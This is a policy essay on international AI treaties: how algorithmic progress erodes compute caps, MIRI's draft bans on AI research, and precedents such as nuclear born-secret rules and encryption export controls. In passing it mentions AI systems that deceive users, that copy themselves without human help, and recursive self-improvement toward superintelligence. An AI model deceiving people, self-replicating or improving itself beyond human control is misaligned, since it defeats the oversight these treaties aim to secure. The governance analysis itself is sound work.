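How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C ÷ gᵗ after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. The draft would ban the computation for a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, but after that time a developer could reach the same capability with 10²⁴ FLOP and comply.

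The most widely used value of g comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of several hundred historical language models. Scher and colleagues round it to 3. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues quote it as 2.83 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and arrive at about 2.1 by a different method. They also cite a critic who thinks statistical bias may have inflated the total gain in the earlier study about tenfold. The values of 6 and 60 in the table illustrate what much faster progress would do, for example if AI systems took over much of AI research.

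| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Basis | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 |
| 2.83 | Ho and colleagues, as Gundlach and colleagues quote them | 2.2 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, as Scher and colleagues round the figure | 2.1 |
| 6 | Illustration | 1.3 |
| 60 | Illustration | 0.6 |

Published estimates disagree, but they all imply that after two or three years a fixed threshold will let through a system that would have needed ten times as much computing power when the threshold was set. A sudden jump in efficiency is harder to plan for. If the hospital team's method worked equally well on language models, publishing it would deliver a year's average progress at once.

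The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. At a threefold yearly gain, 16 chips could do a year from now what takes 48 today. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year and to one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try.

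Most drafts deal with the erosion of thresholds by letting officials revise them. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers suggest doing so every couple of months. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. But a lower threshold brings more people under the rule, and they are harder to find because they need fewer chips. Lowering the threshold also can't undo training that was legal before the change.

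### How much computing does an innovation take?

The erosion would slow if researchers needed large amounts of computing to discover better methods, because a cap would then restrict those discoveries too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations that their developers had used in pretraining, the main stage of training, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper, and calculated the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

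The amounts of computing power were often tiny. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, usually because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations and could be tested without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. Work on ZeRO, a technique for training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, which the draft agreement would have required to be kept in a monitored facility.

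Barnett then estimated that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations equal to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries because they already have enough chips for this kind of work.

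Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the draft agreement, so the finding supports a policy he already favoured. But the errors he describes could lead him to either underestimate or overestimate a cap's effect. He counted only successful experiments that reached a paper, left out later work to prove that an idea held up in larger models, and had no data on methods that companies like OpenAI and Google keep secret. These omissions make innovation appear to have needed less computing power than it did. However, researchers under a cap would use computing power more sparingly, stop weak experiments earlier and let their chips run for longer, so a cap might have prevented even fewer innovations than he calculated.

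Computing requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware capacity grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations using a significant number of operations would reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap could then restrict research much more than it would have in the past. However, a trend based on a few dozen papers is weak support for a forecast, and researchers may have used far more computing power than they needed when it was plentiful.

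Barnett's cap on operations also differs from the draft agreement's thresholds because it covers everything a researcher does over some period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. The draft limits each training run separately, although it counts a large search over training settings as one run. A laboratory in a monitored data centre could therefore train hundreds of different small models at 10²¹ FLOP each without needing approval under the training thresholds. If most useful experiments are small, as his data suggest, limits on single runs will slow research even less than his results imply.

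### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing each innovation saved, rather than counting innovations, which would give a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. If an old method needs 100 units of computing to reach a certain performance and a new one needs 20, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

They started with a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements gave a less than twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, a kind of network that language researchers used before 2017. Ho and colleagues had estimated a far larger gain, 22,000-fold, for 2012 to 2023.

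Size explained much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the gap widened as the models grew. The transformer's gain was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the move to an early transformer. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else added about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is suitable because the gains multiply.

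Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Developers who could not scale up would miss most of the gain from methods that work best at large scale, and might not recognise a good one because it looked modest in a small test.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding is compatible with Barnett's because the two studies measured different things. Barnett estimated how much computing power it took to develop an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much the innovation helped at each model size. The transformer took little computing power to develop and became more valuable as models grew. Even the smallest tests showed a gain of 8, so its benefit was not especially easy to miss.

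How far this supports a compute cap depends on where the cap is set. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would permit runs more than 70 times larger than the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, so developers could get all the gains the study measured. The cap would block only improvements that need even larger runs to work, and nobody knows how many of these remain undiscovered.

The experimental results must also be extrapolated a long way. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more, so a small error in the slope of a curve could change the total a great deal. The two large innovations kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way. But their study stopped at 2023 and did not cover reinforcement learning or reasoning models, which work through a problem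 at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, an improvement that a cap on pretraining alone would not have covered.

Their study also shows why a single value of g can mislead. A series of ever larger transformers with one further efficiency technique appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size, so by that measure it doesn't improve at all. A regulator setting a threshold needs to know how much future methods will improve on today's, and historical averages based on old networks can't provide that.

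### A cap as the main instrument

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) relies most heavily on the threshold. The draft treaty bans civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires governments to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, but the compute cap is the part inspectors could check. The draft defines algorithmic improvement but does not restrict it. Governments would instead meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

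At a threefold yearly gain, the reviewers would have to lower the ban to 10²³ after about two years. After a little more than six, it would reach 10²¹, where regulation originally started, and many ordinary projects would be illegal. Proposed limits have instead risen. A 2025 proposal by Miotti and others puts the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Governments may find it easier to accept a limit above what their companies are already doing, but a higher limit also allows stronger models.

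A smaller problem with the 2023 draft is that its definition of an operation covers only 32-bit arithmetic. Read literally, this would exclude most of the work in a modern training run, which developers do at lower precision to save time. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

### A threshold that triggers an audit

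Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which crossing a computing-power threshold would trigger an examination rather than end a project. Public AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test any model above it during development, and auditors would examine the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make sure that development paused. Unlike some other drafts, this one makes no exception for an international laboratory.

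Auditing models above a compute threshold would restrict civilian research less than banning them, because a large but harmless model could go ahead. The exact threshold would also matter less. However, models below it would not be audited, and algorithmic progress would make them more capable every year. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes lower the threshold or add other measures, which helps only if the institutes notice this progress in time.

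The treaty also depends on tests that can justify stopping a project. Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation as an immature science and quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests can't certify a system as safe. They report one researcher's view that a model which fails a test of dangerous skills is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. An institute would therefore often have grounds for concern but not the proof a government might demand before halting a costly project.

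### Limiting computing and research together

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for adding research limits to a compute cap. Methods improve steadily, they sometimes improve in sudden jumps, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing than today's. Barnett's results support the first reason, since about half of the innovations he studied would still have been possible under a very strict cap. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress that depends more on scale, which somewhat weakens the first reason, but most of the gain they found came from one change of network design, which strengthens the second. There is little evidence either way on the third, but a rule that counts AI chips would do little to restrict such an approach if it appeared.

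The case for some control on research is therefore reasonably strong if the aim is to hold capabilities down for decades, as Scher and colleagues intend. It is weaker if governments want only a few years' delay, which a conservative threshold might provide alone. These studies show that a compute cap leaves a gap, but not that a research limit would work. Filling the gap could require supervising thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

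Research limits also wouldn't fix the short breakout time. The draft lets existing data centres keep running under monitoring. A government that expelled the inspectors from a centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the permitted maximum, in about a month. Iran's estimated breakout time under the 2015 nuclear deal was at least a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories could extend the warning to a decade or more, but they chose to leave them in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

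### The case against the nuclear model

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation that all these drafts draw on. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no input that governments can withhold as they can enriched uranium or plutonium. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up in chipmaking eventually. Better algorithms, which anyone can copy, also reduce the need for chips. They also say that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees.

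The argument about inputs is partly right, but Iran learned to enrich uranium despite international opposition, and chipmaking is at least as hard to learn and depends on fewer suppliers. The smuggling happened under export controls, which license sales. The draft agreement would also track chips after they are sold, which might work better, though nobody has tried it on this scale. Horowitz and Kahn also have in mind a group of countries that keeps technology from its rivals. If China were part of an agreement, it would have less reason to smuggle chips, although it would still have to trust the inspectors.

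Their point about algorithms is much harder to answer, and Barnett's study supports it. AI's value increases gradually, which is also a problem for thresholds because nothing in particular happens at 10²⁴ FLOP. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards and existing institutions that govern particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Those bodies could check a medical model before hospitals used it, but they were not set up to stop a company from training a dangerous general model for its own use.

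Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up. A compute limit works in much the same way. If a dangerous capability needed 100 times the permitted computing today and efficiency tripled each year, a fixed threshold would delay it for about four years. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the delay would be about six years. Both figures assume that nobody cheats and that there is no sudden improvement.

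## Draft bans on specific kinds of AI research

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would restrict AI research, under Article VIII, as well as chips. No government has adopted it. Their main reason for restricting research is that a cap on computing power lasts longer if nobody is finding ways to need less of it. They expect that much better training methods are possible, since people learn from far less data than current models need.

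### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII begins with a general test. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make compliance harder to verify. It then names four categories:

- improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities "toward superintelligent performance", or dramatically reduce the computing needed to develop it;
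- ways of spreading training over separate sites that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed specifically to evade the FLOP thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The word "includes" introduces the list, so other research could also qualify. Banning the two categories of chip research protects the limits on computing power. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide, and chips made in a new way could fall outside the tracked supply chain.

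The draft encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, and leaves it unrestricted. This exemption covers only work that does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so a medical project could still be restricted.

### Controlled research, banned research and who decides

A Research Controls division would classify all restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent banned research. Section T of the Iran deal made a similar split, but its negotiators specified in the text which items could go ahead with approval. Article VIII leaves every classification to the division and gives it no criteria. The drafters' notes call for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train.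 That is much broader than the article itself, which uses the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically".

Governments must also not assist, encourage or share banned research. Forbidden help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and supplying controlled chips. The drafters were thinking of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its part of the project. The clause doesn't mention controlled research, so a university could presumably keep teaching a controlled subject until the division reclassified it.

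Every member government sends a representative to the division, which answers questions about the boundaries and can change them. Scher and colleagues compare it to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret. The United States and China, initially the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, could each veto a change. The 30-day emergency power to change the computing thresholds also covers these boundaries, but a change lasting more than 30 days would need the council's approval. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that fundamental changes would need a formal amendment.

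Article VIII relies on the ordinary procedure for changes, but Article III omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose definitions the technical body may propose to change. This is probably a slip, but a company fighting a new restriction would notice it.

### The version published with the book

An earlier draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. The research limits in the draft's Article VIII include the same two chip categories but are otherwise much broader. They cover any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would increase capability or efficiency, however slightly. They also cover all decentralised training methods, training methods optimised for consumer hardware, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The article has no exemption for specific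 applications.

The two wordings would often treat the same project differently.

| Project | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital team's training method, which needs a third of the computing | Restricted if it works on general-purpose AI and a threefold saving counts as dramatic | Restricted if it works on frontier models |
| A program that plans nurses' shifts from written rules, with no machine learning | Unrestricted | Restricted |
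| A way to train small scan readers on gaming computers | Unrestricted, unless it would also allow ASI development outside monitored facilities | Restricted |
| A better way to word questions for an existing model | Probably unrestricted | Probably unrestricted |
| A more efficient speech-recognition chip for hearing aids | In a restricted category, but the general test may exempt it | Restricted |

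If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines AI to include any computer system that performs tasks requiring planning, so shift-planning software counts as AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition may be too broad, and want to refine it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. They keep it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to seek superintelligence by some other route. Their version addresses that risk by restricting research on other kinds of AI only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence. This spares shift-planning software and seems clearly better.

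The book's draft also gives the final decision to a different group, a 15-member council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The council could approve a change to the research limits by majority vote. The United States and China could therefore both be outvoted on what their own companies may study, which would make the treaty harder for them to accept. The drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and offer the text as an illustration.

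### Four borderline cases

A team designing a drug-discovery model might invent an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that needs a tenth of the usual computing. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the team may go on building the model, because drug discovery is a permitted application, but the optimiser is restricted if it would also work on general-purpose AI. A tenfold saving is surely dramatic, since even the transformer saved less. The hospital team's threefold saving is harder to classify, because the draft has no numerical threshold.

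It would also be hard to establish whether the optimiser works on general-purpose AI, because somebody would have to try it on a language model, which is itself research into better training of general-purpose AI. The division could allow the test as controlled research, but if it succeeded, the testers would learn how to train large models more cheaply.

Article VIII doesn't settle whether the team may keep using the optimiser for drug research. Article IX requires each government to provide a secure way of reporting and containing accidental discoveries, which suggests the team would at least have to keep the method to itself. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body, so the team could not train a large drug model with the optimiser until the body had added it.

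If an engineer found a way to run current language models on half as many chips, the work would be unrestricted under a literal reading of the first category, which covers only methods of training. However, the drafters' notes include inference algorithms among the research that a ban would need to cover.

Cheaper inference can also make training cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task, so halving the cost of an attempt could save a great deal. A method that only stores the answers to frequently asked questions should be lawful, because it would do little for training. The text is unclear about methods that speed up every attempt. Restricting such methods would raise costs for civilians, even though the agreement is supposed to let them keep using existing models.

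The book's version covers research on the efficiency of AI "use", but only if it improves methods used to create frontier models, and it excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. It would probably restrict research on compressing a model by rounding its parameters, but not on storing answers for reuse.

Suppose twenty hospitals, each with eight H100s, want to train a shared cancer model without moving patient records. The chip rule would stop them before the research rule applied, because 160 chips working on one job count as a single cluster and have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen hospitals with one chip each would stay within the limit and could use a published method without doing any restricted research.

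If the hospitals invented a better method of distributed training, for example one that tolerates slow internet connections, its legality would depend on how far it could be scaled up. The draft would allow a method that works only for small models but restrict one that would let somebody train a very powerful general model across hidden sites, even if the hospitals only wanted to protect their patients' privacy. MIRI's summary lists distributed training as restricted without mentioning this condition, so a government that relied on the summary would expect a much wider ban.

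Some safety research also raises capability. For example, researchers might develop a way of training a general-purpose model to check its own reasoning, so that it deceives users less often but also solves harder problems. The first category would cover this research if the gain in capability were significant, and Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. Article IV allows special permission for safety evaluations, but that permission concerns the size of training runs.

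Controlled status would be sensible, although the article doesn't require it. The choice matters because Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has years of proven success. A division that banned too much of this work would prolong the agreement.

One critic in an online discussion of the draft thought that a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment research, and wanted researchers to study the most capable models they could handle safely. Scher and colleagues call a related plan, in which AI systems would do the alignment research themselves, an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. This is a reasonable objection to building stronger AI for that purpose, but not a reason to stop safety research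 on existing models.

### Drawing the line by technique

A rule that names techniques is the easiest to follow. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that ruled out particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Laboratories could tell from the descriptions whether the guidelines ruled out an experiment they were planning.

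Article VIII is meant to restrict the search for new techniques, but a list of banned techniques can't include one that nobody has invented. The whitelist in Article IV avoids this problem by excluding every new technique until officials approve it. That is practical for a large training run, where inspectors have the code. Applied to all research, it would forbid anything new, including in medicine.

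A ban could also use numerical proxies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. Developers could count the code before training. The test score would be weaker evidence because, as Scher notes, testers can't currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

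Other proposals would restrict the automation of AI research. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States open the world's chip supply to China on equal terms if China bans recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Such a ban would not affect the drug and hospital teams, because people made their discoveries. But it would have to distinguish an AI system that does research from one that helps a researcher write code, and companies could move gradually from one to the other. People building frontier models signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. The letter did not define how the pacing would work, according to the Center for American Progress.

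### Drawing the line by effect

Article VIII relies mainly on the effect of the research, so it can cover the drug team's optimiser whatever the team calls its project. A participant in the online discussion suggested a simple version of this test, which would ban any system that other researchers can copy into another field and that works well there. This version would ban the hospital team's method, but also a great many harmless statistical tools.

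A measurable version of the ban could restrict any method that cuts the computing needed for training by more than an agreed factor on a standard set of small models. This would define "dramatically" for researchers. However, the test would underestimate methods whose benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and it would come only after a method had been discovered.

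*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 forum post, discusses proposed bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive tasks. Its main objection is that if a law bans AI that could cause human extinction, nobody can apply the law until it is too late. The book's treaty comes close to this, since it defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its limits on training and research at least apply earlier.

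*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) questioned whether a fuzzy definition would defeat a ban, since courts apply fuzzy definitions all the time. In a post replying to it, the lawyer argues that society can survive an occasional wrong verdict in a murder trial but not a mistake about AGI, and that companies will work right up to an unclear line if they risk only a fine. The lawyer calls for precise limits on dangerous precursors, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, and for liability regardless of intent.

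The post cites 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as treaty thresholds, but the IAEA uses these quantities to plan its inspections, and a state may lawfully hold much more under safeguards. Precise capability limits would still be useful for finished models. They would be less useful for research because a better optimiser, for example, can't copy itself or deceive anyone, and becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it to train a powerful model.

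### Drawing the line by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. Its general-purpose criterion defines every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

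Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a city may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a much smaller amount in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. The ban covers chlorine even though it isn't on the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. The ban also covers chemicals that nobody had listed or even invented when the treaty was written. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only after an attacker used one in England in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

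Applying the criterion requires evidence of purpose beyond the owner's word. Quantities provide some, since ten tonnes of chlorine would have an obvious use at a waterworks but not in a private flat. Declarations and inspections provide more. Inspectors could never check every toxic chemical, so they start with those listed in the schedules. National criminal laws extend the ban to companies and individuals.

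AI has some equivalent evidence of purpose. Eight chips are consistent with a hospital training a model on scans, but a hospital with a thousand chips and a copy of the public internet would need to explain why it has them. A purpose test could therefore help to expose a general AI project disguised as a medical one. It could also apply directly to companies that say they want to build superintelligence, though they could try to avoid it by describing their purpose differently. The book's draft makes that harder by presuming that unauthorised development above its training limits is aimed at ASI, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

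The purpose criterion works much less well for a discovery made in good faith. The danger from chlorine depends on the purpose of whoever holds it, but others can use the hospital team's published method for harm, whatever the team intended. A rule for research that others can reuse has to be based at least partly on effect, awkward as that is. Purpose is more useful as evidence about who is hiding something.

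### Objections to the draft

Critics doubt that anyone can apply a test of effect in advance. Scher agrees that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and his paper deliberately leaves open which research should be "restricted", a term he uses only for banned research. When a reader in the online discussion summarised Article VIII as a committee that decides what to ban, one of the drafters replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

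The draft's partial remedy is to let researchers ask the division for a ruling, which helps only those who already suspect a problem.

The restrictions could also grow. The drafters' notes mention possible future limits on brain-inspired AI, connectomics (the mapping of connections in the brain) and consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Scher and colleagues say they want the rules to be as narrow as possible, and a veto by either power could stop an expansion after 30 days. The same veto could also stop the division from narrowing a category that turned out to be harmless. Researchers may request a change, but Article VIII gives them no right of appeal.

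Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI. They expect negligible damage outside the AI field, though the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad" within it. That estimate looks optimistic, because medicine and other sciences borrow many of their methods from general AI research. A criminal ban would also discourage lawful work that resembled banned research. Scher informally expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The forecast doesn't cover neighbouring fields, but careful universities would probably avoid them until the division had ruled. A clearer definition of banned research would help, and tsvibt suggests it might also make researchers doing other kinds of AI work less opposed to a ban.

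Many people think that no government could ban AI research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called the idea "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid people to build biological weapons. His other precedents resemble a ban on AI research more closely but were less strict. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research stopped only government funding, as he pointed out, and the scientists at Asilomar acted voluntarily. None of these cases involved a compulsory ban on improving a technology that hospitals and businesses use every day.

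The division would gain a great deal of power. Scher warns that officials could misuse compliance checks to suppress legitimate research or carry out political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison will persuade readers who think superintelligence is close, but it gives others little reason to accept the division's authority.

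The division could also be too lenient. A participant in the online discussion expected the committee to face heavy pressure to relax its rules, and thought the committee could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. Publishing the rulings would let outsiders see whether they had become too strict or too lax. But a useful ruling would have to describe the research, and when the division banned a promising method, the description could tell other researchers what to try.

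## Secrecy and publication rules, and their legal limits

A government can allow a line of research but restrict who learns the results. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead prohibits dangerous AI research. Secrecy slows the spread of a method, but the laboratory that found it can go on using and improving it. Secrecy is therefore better suited to keeping dangerous methods from terrorists or rival states than to limiting what the leading laboratory might build.

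### Information that is secret from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of restricted data. Since 1954 the category has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy. Only information the government has removed from the category is exempt, according to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*.

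Restricted data is "born secret", whereas most classified information becomes secret when an official classifies it. A physicist working alone with her own money can therefore create restricted data without any official knowing. The press lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the government needn't show that anybody had classified the information or leaked it. It only has to show that the information fits the definition and that the person disclosing it had reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

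The Department of Energy decides what information may be removed from the Restricted Data category. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 relaxed the test to allow release when it posed no "undue risk", partly to help civilian nuclear power. The U.S. Code's *Title 42* also lets officials return some information to the category, though this achieves little once people have read it.

Nuclear secrecy had practical advantages that secrecy in AI lacks. Specialists could usually recognise a weapons secret, rediscovering it took outsiders years, and it was little use without a reactor or an enrichment plant. The hospital team's training method looks like an ordinary cost saving, another team could find it independently, and a company could try it on rented chips the same day. If large efficiency gains were born secret, the team might break the law by emailing colleagues about the method before anyone realised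 what they had found.

### Secrecy orders and export licences

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. More than 5,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years, some on inventions that the government neither funded nor owned. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after his university protested.

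An inventor who receives a secrecy order at least knows that the rule applies. However, the government learns of the invention only if someone applies for a patent, and the hospital team could post its paper online without applying for one.

Export controls restrict knowledge as well as goods. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. A laboratory may need a licence before a visiting researcher can read certain designs or source code. The Commerce Department decides most cases involving dual-use technology, and the State Department handles military technology.

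The rules also exempt fundamental research, which is science and engineering research whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. A 1985 directive from President Reagan set the underlying policy that such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify it if national security requires control. A university can lose the exemption by accepting a sponsor's restrictions on publication.

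This gives teams an odd incentive to publish. A team that intends to publish its method needs no licence, while a cautious team that keeps its method private might need one to show it to a single foreign colleague. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would similarly have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that developers had already published. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

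### The hydrogen bomb article

In March 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was preparing to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by the freelance writer Howard Morland, who said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Such a prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

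Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), sets out both sides' arguments. The magazine argued that the material was already public and the danger speculative. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had published on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government in a sworn statement.

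Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that don't work. He cited French physicists who, in the late 1930s, failed to account fully for how neutrons multiply in a chain reaction. No nuclear physicist noticed this for about a year, although the idea later seemed elementary.

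He then compared the possible mistakes. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but the error could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed publication, the result could be nuclear war. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which described events at least three years old. The government had shown that their release would cause little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covered Morland's article.

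Warren's comparison of risks is persuasive for hydrogen bombs but could justify a great deal of censorship. He did not estimate how much the article raised the chance of war. A judge who compares only how bad the outcomes are, and not how likely, will always restrain publication if the feared harm is bad enough. Somebody who expects AI to cause human extinction could apply the same reasoning to almost any paper on better training methods.

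The secret became public anyway. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Another newspaper printed a letter in which a private citizen, Charles Hansen, disclosed the secret. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only a dismissal on 1 October.

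The case therefore settled very little law. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional or whether information can be born secret. Other courts can cite Warren's opinion but don't have to follow it. The case showed more clearly that an injunction works badly when many people can assemble the same secret from a library, and that it may encourage them to try.

### When code was a munition

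From 1954 the United States classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it without approval was a crime. The rule caused little trouble while armies and spies were the main users of encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and a practical system soon followed. By the 1990s online trade needed strong encryption, but American companies had to sell weaker versions abroad. Activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

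Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, but it withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing.

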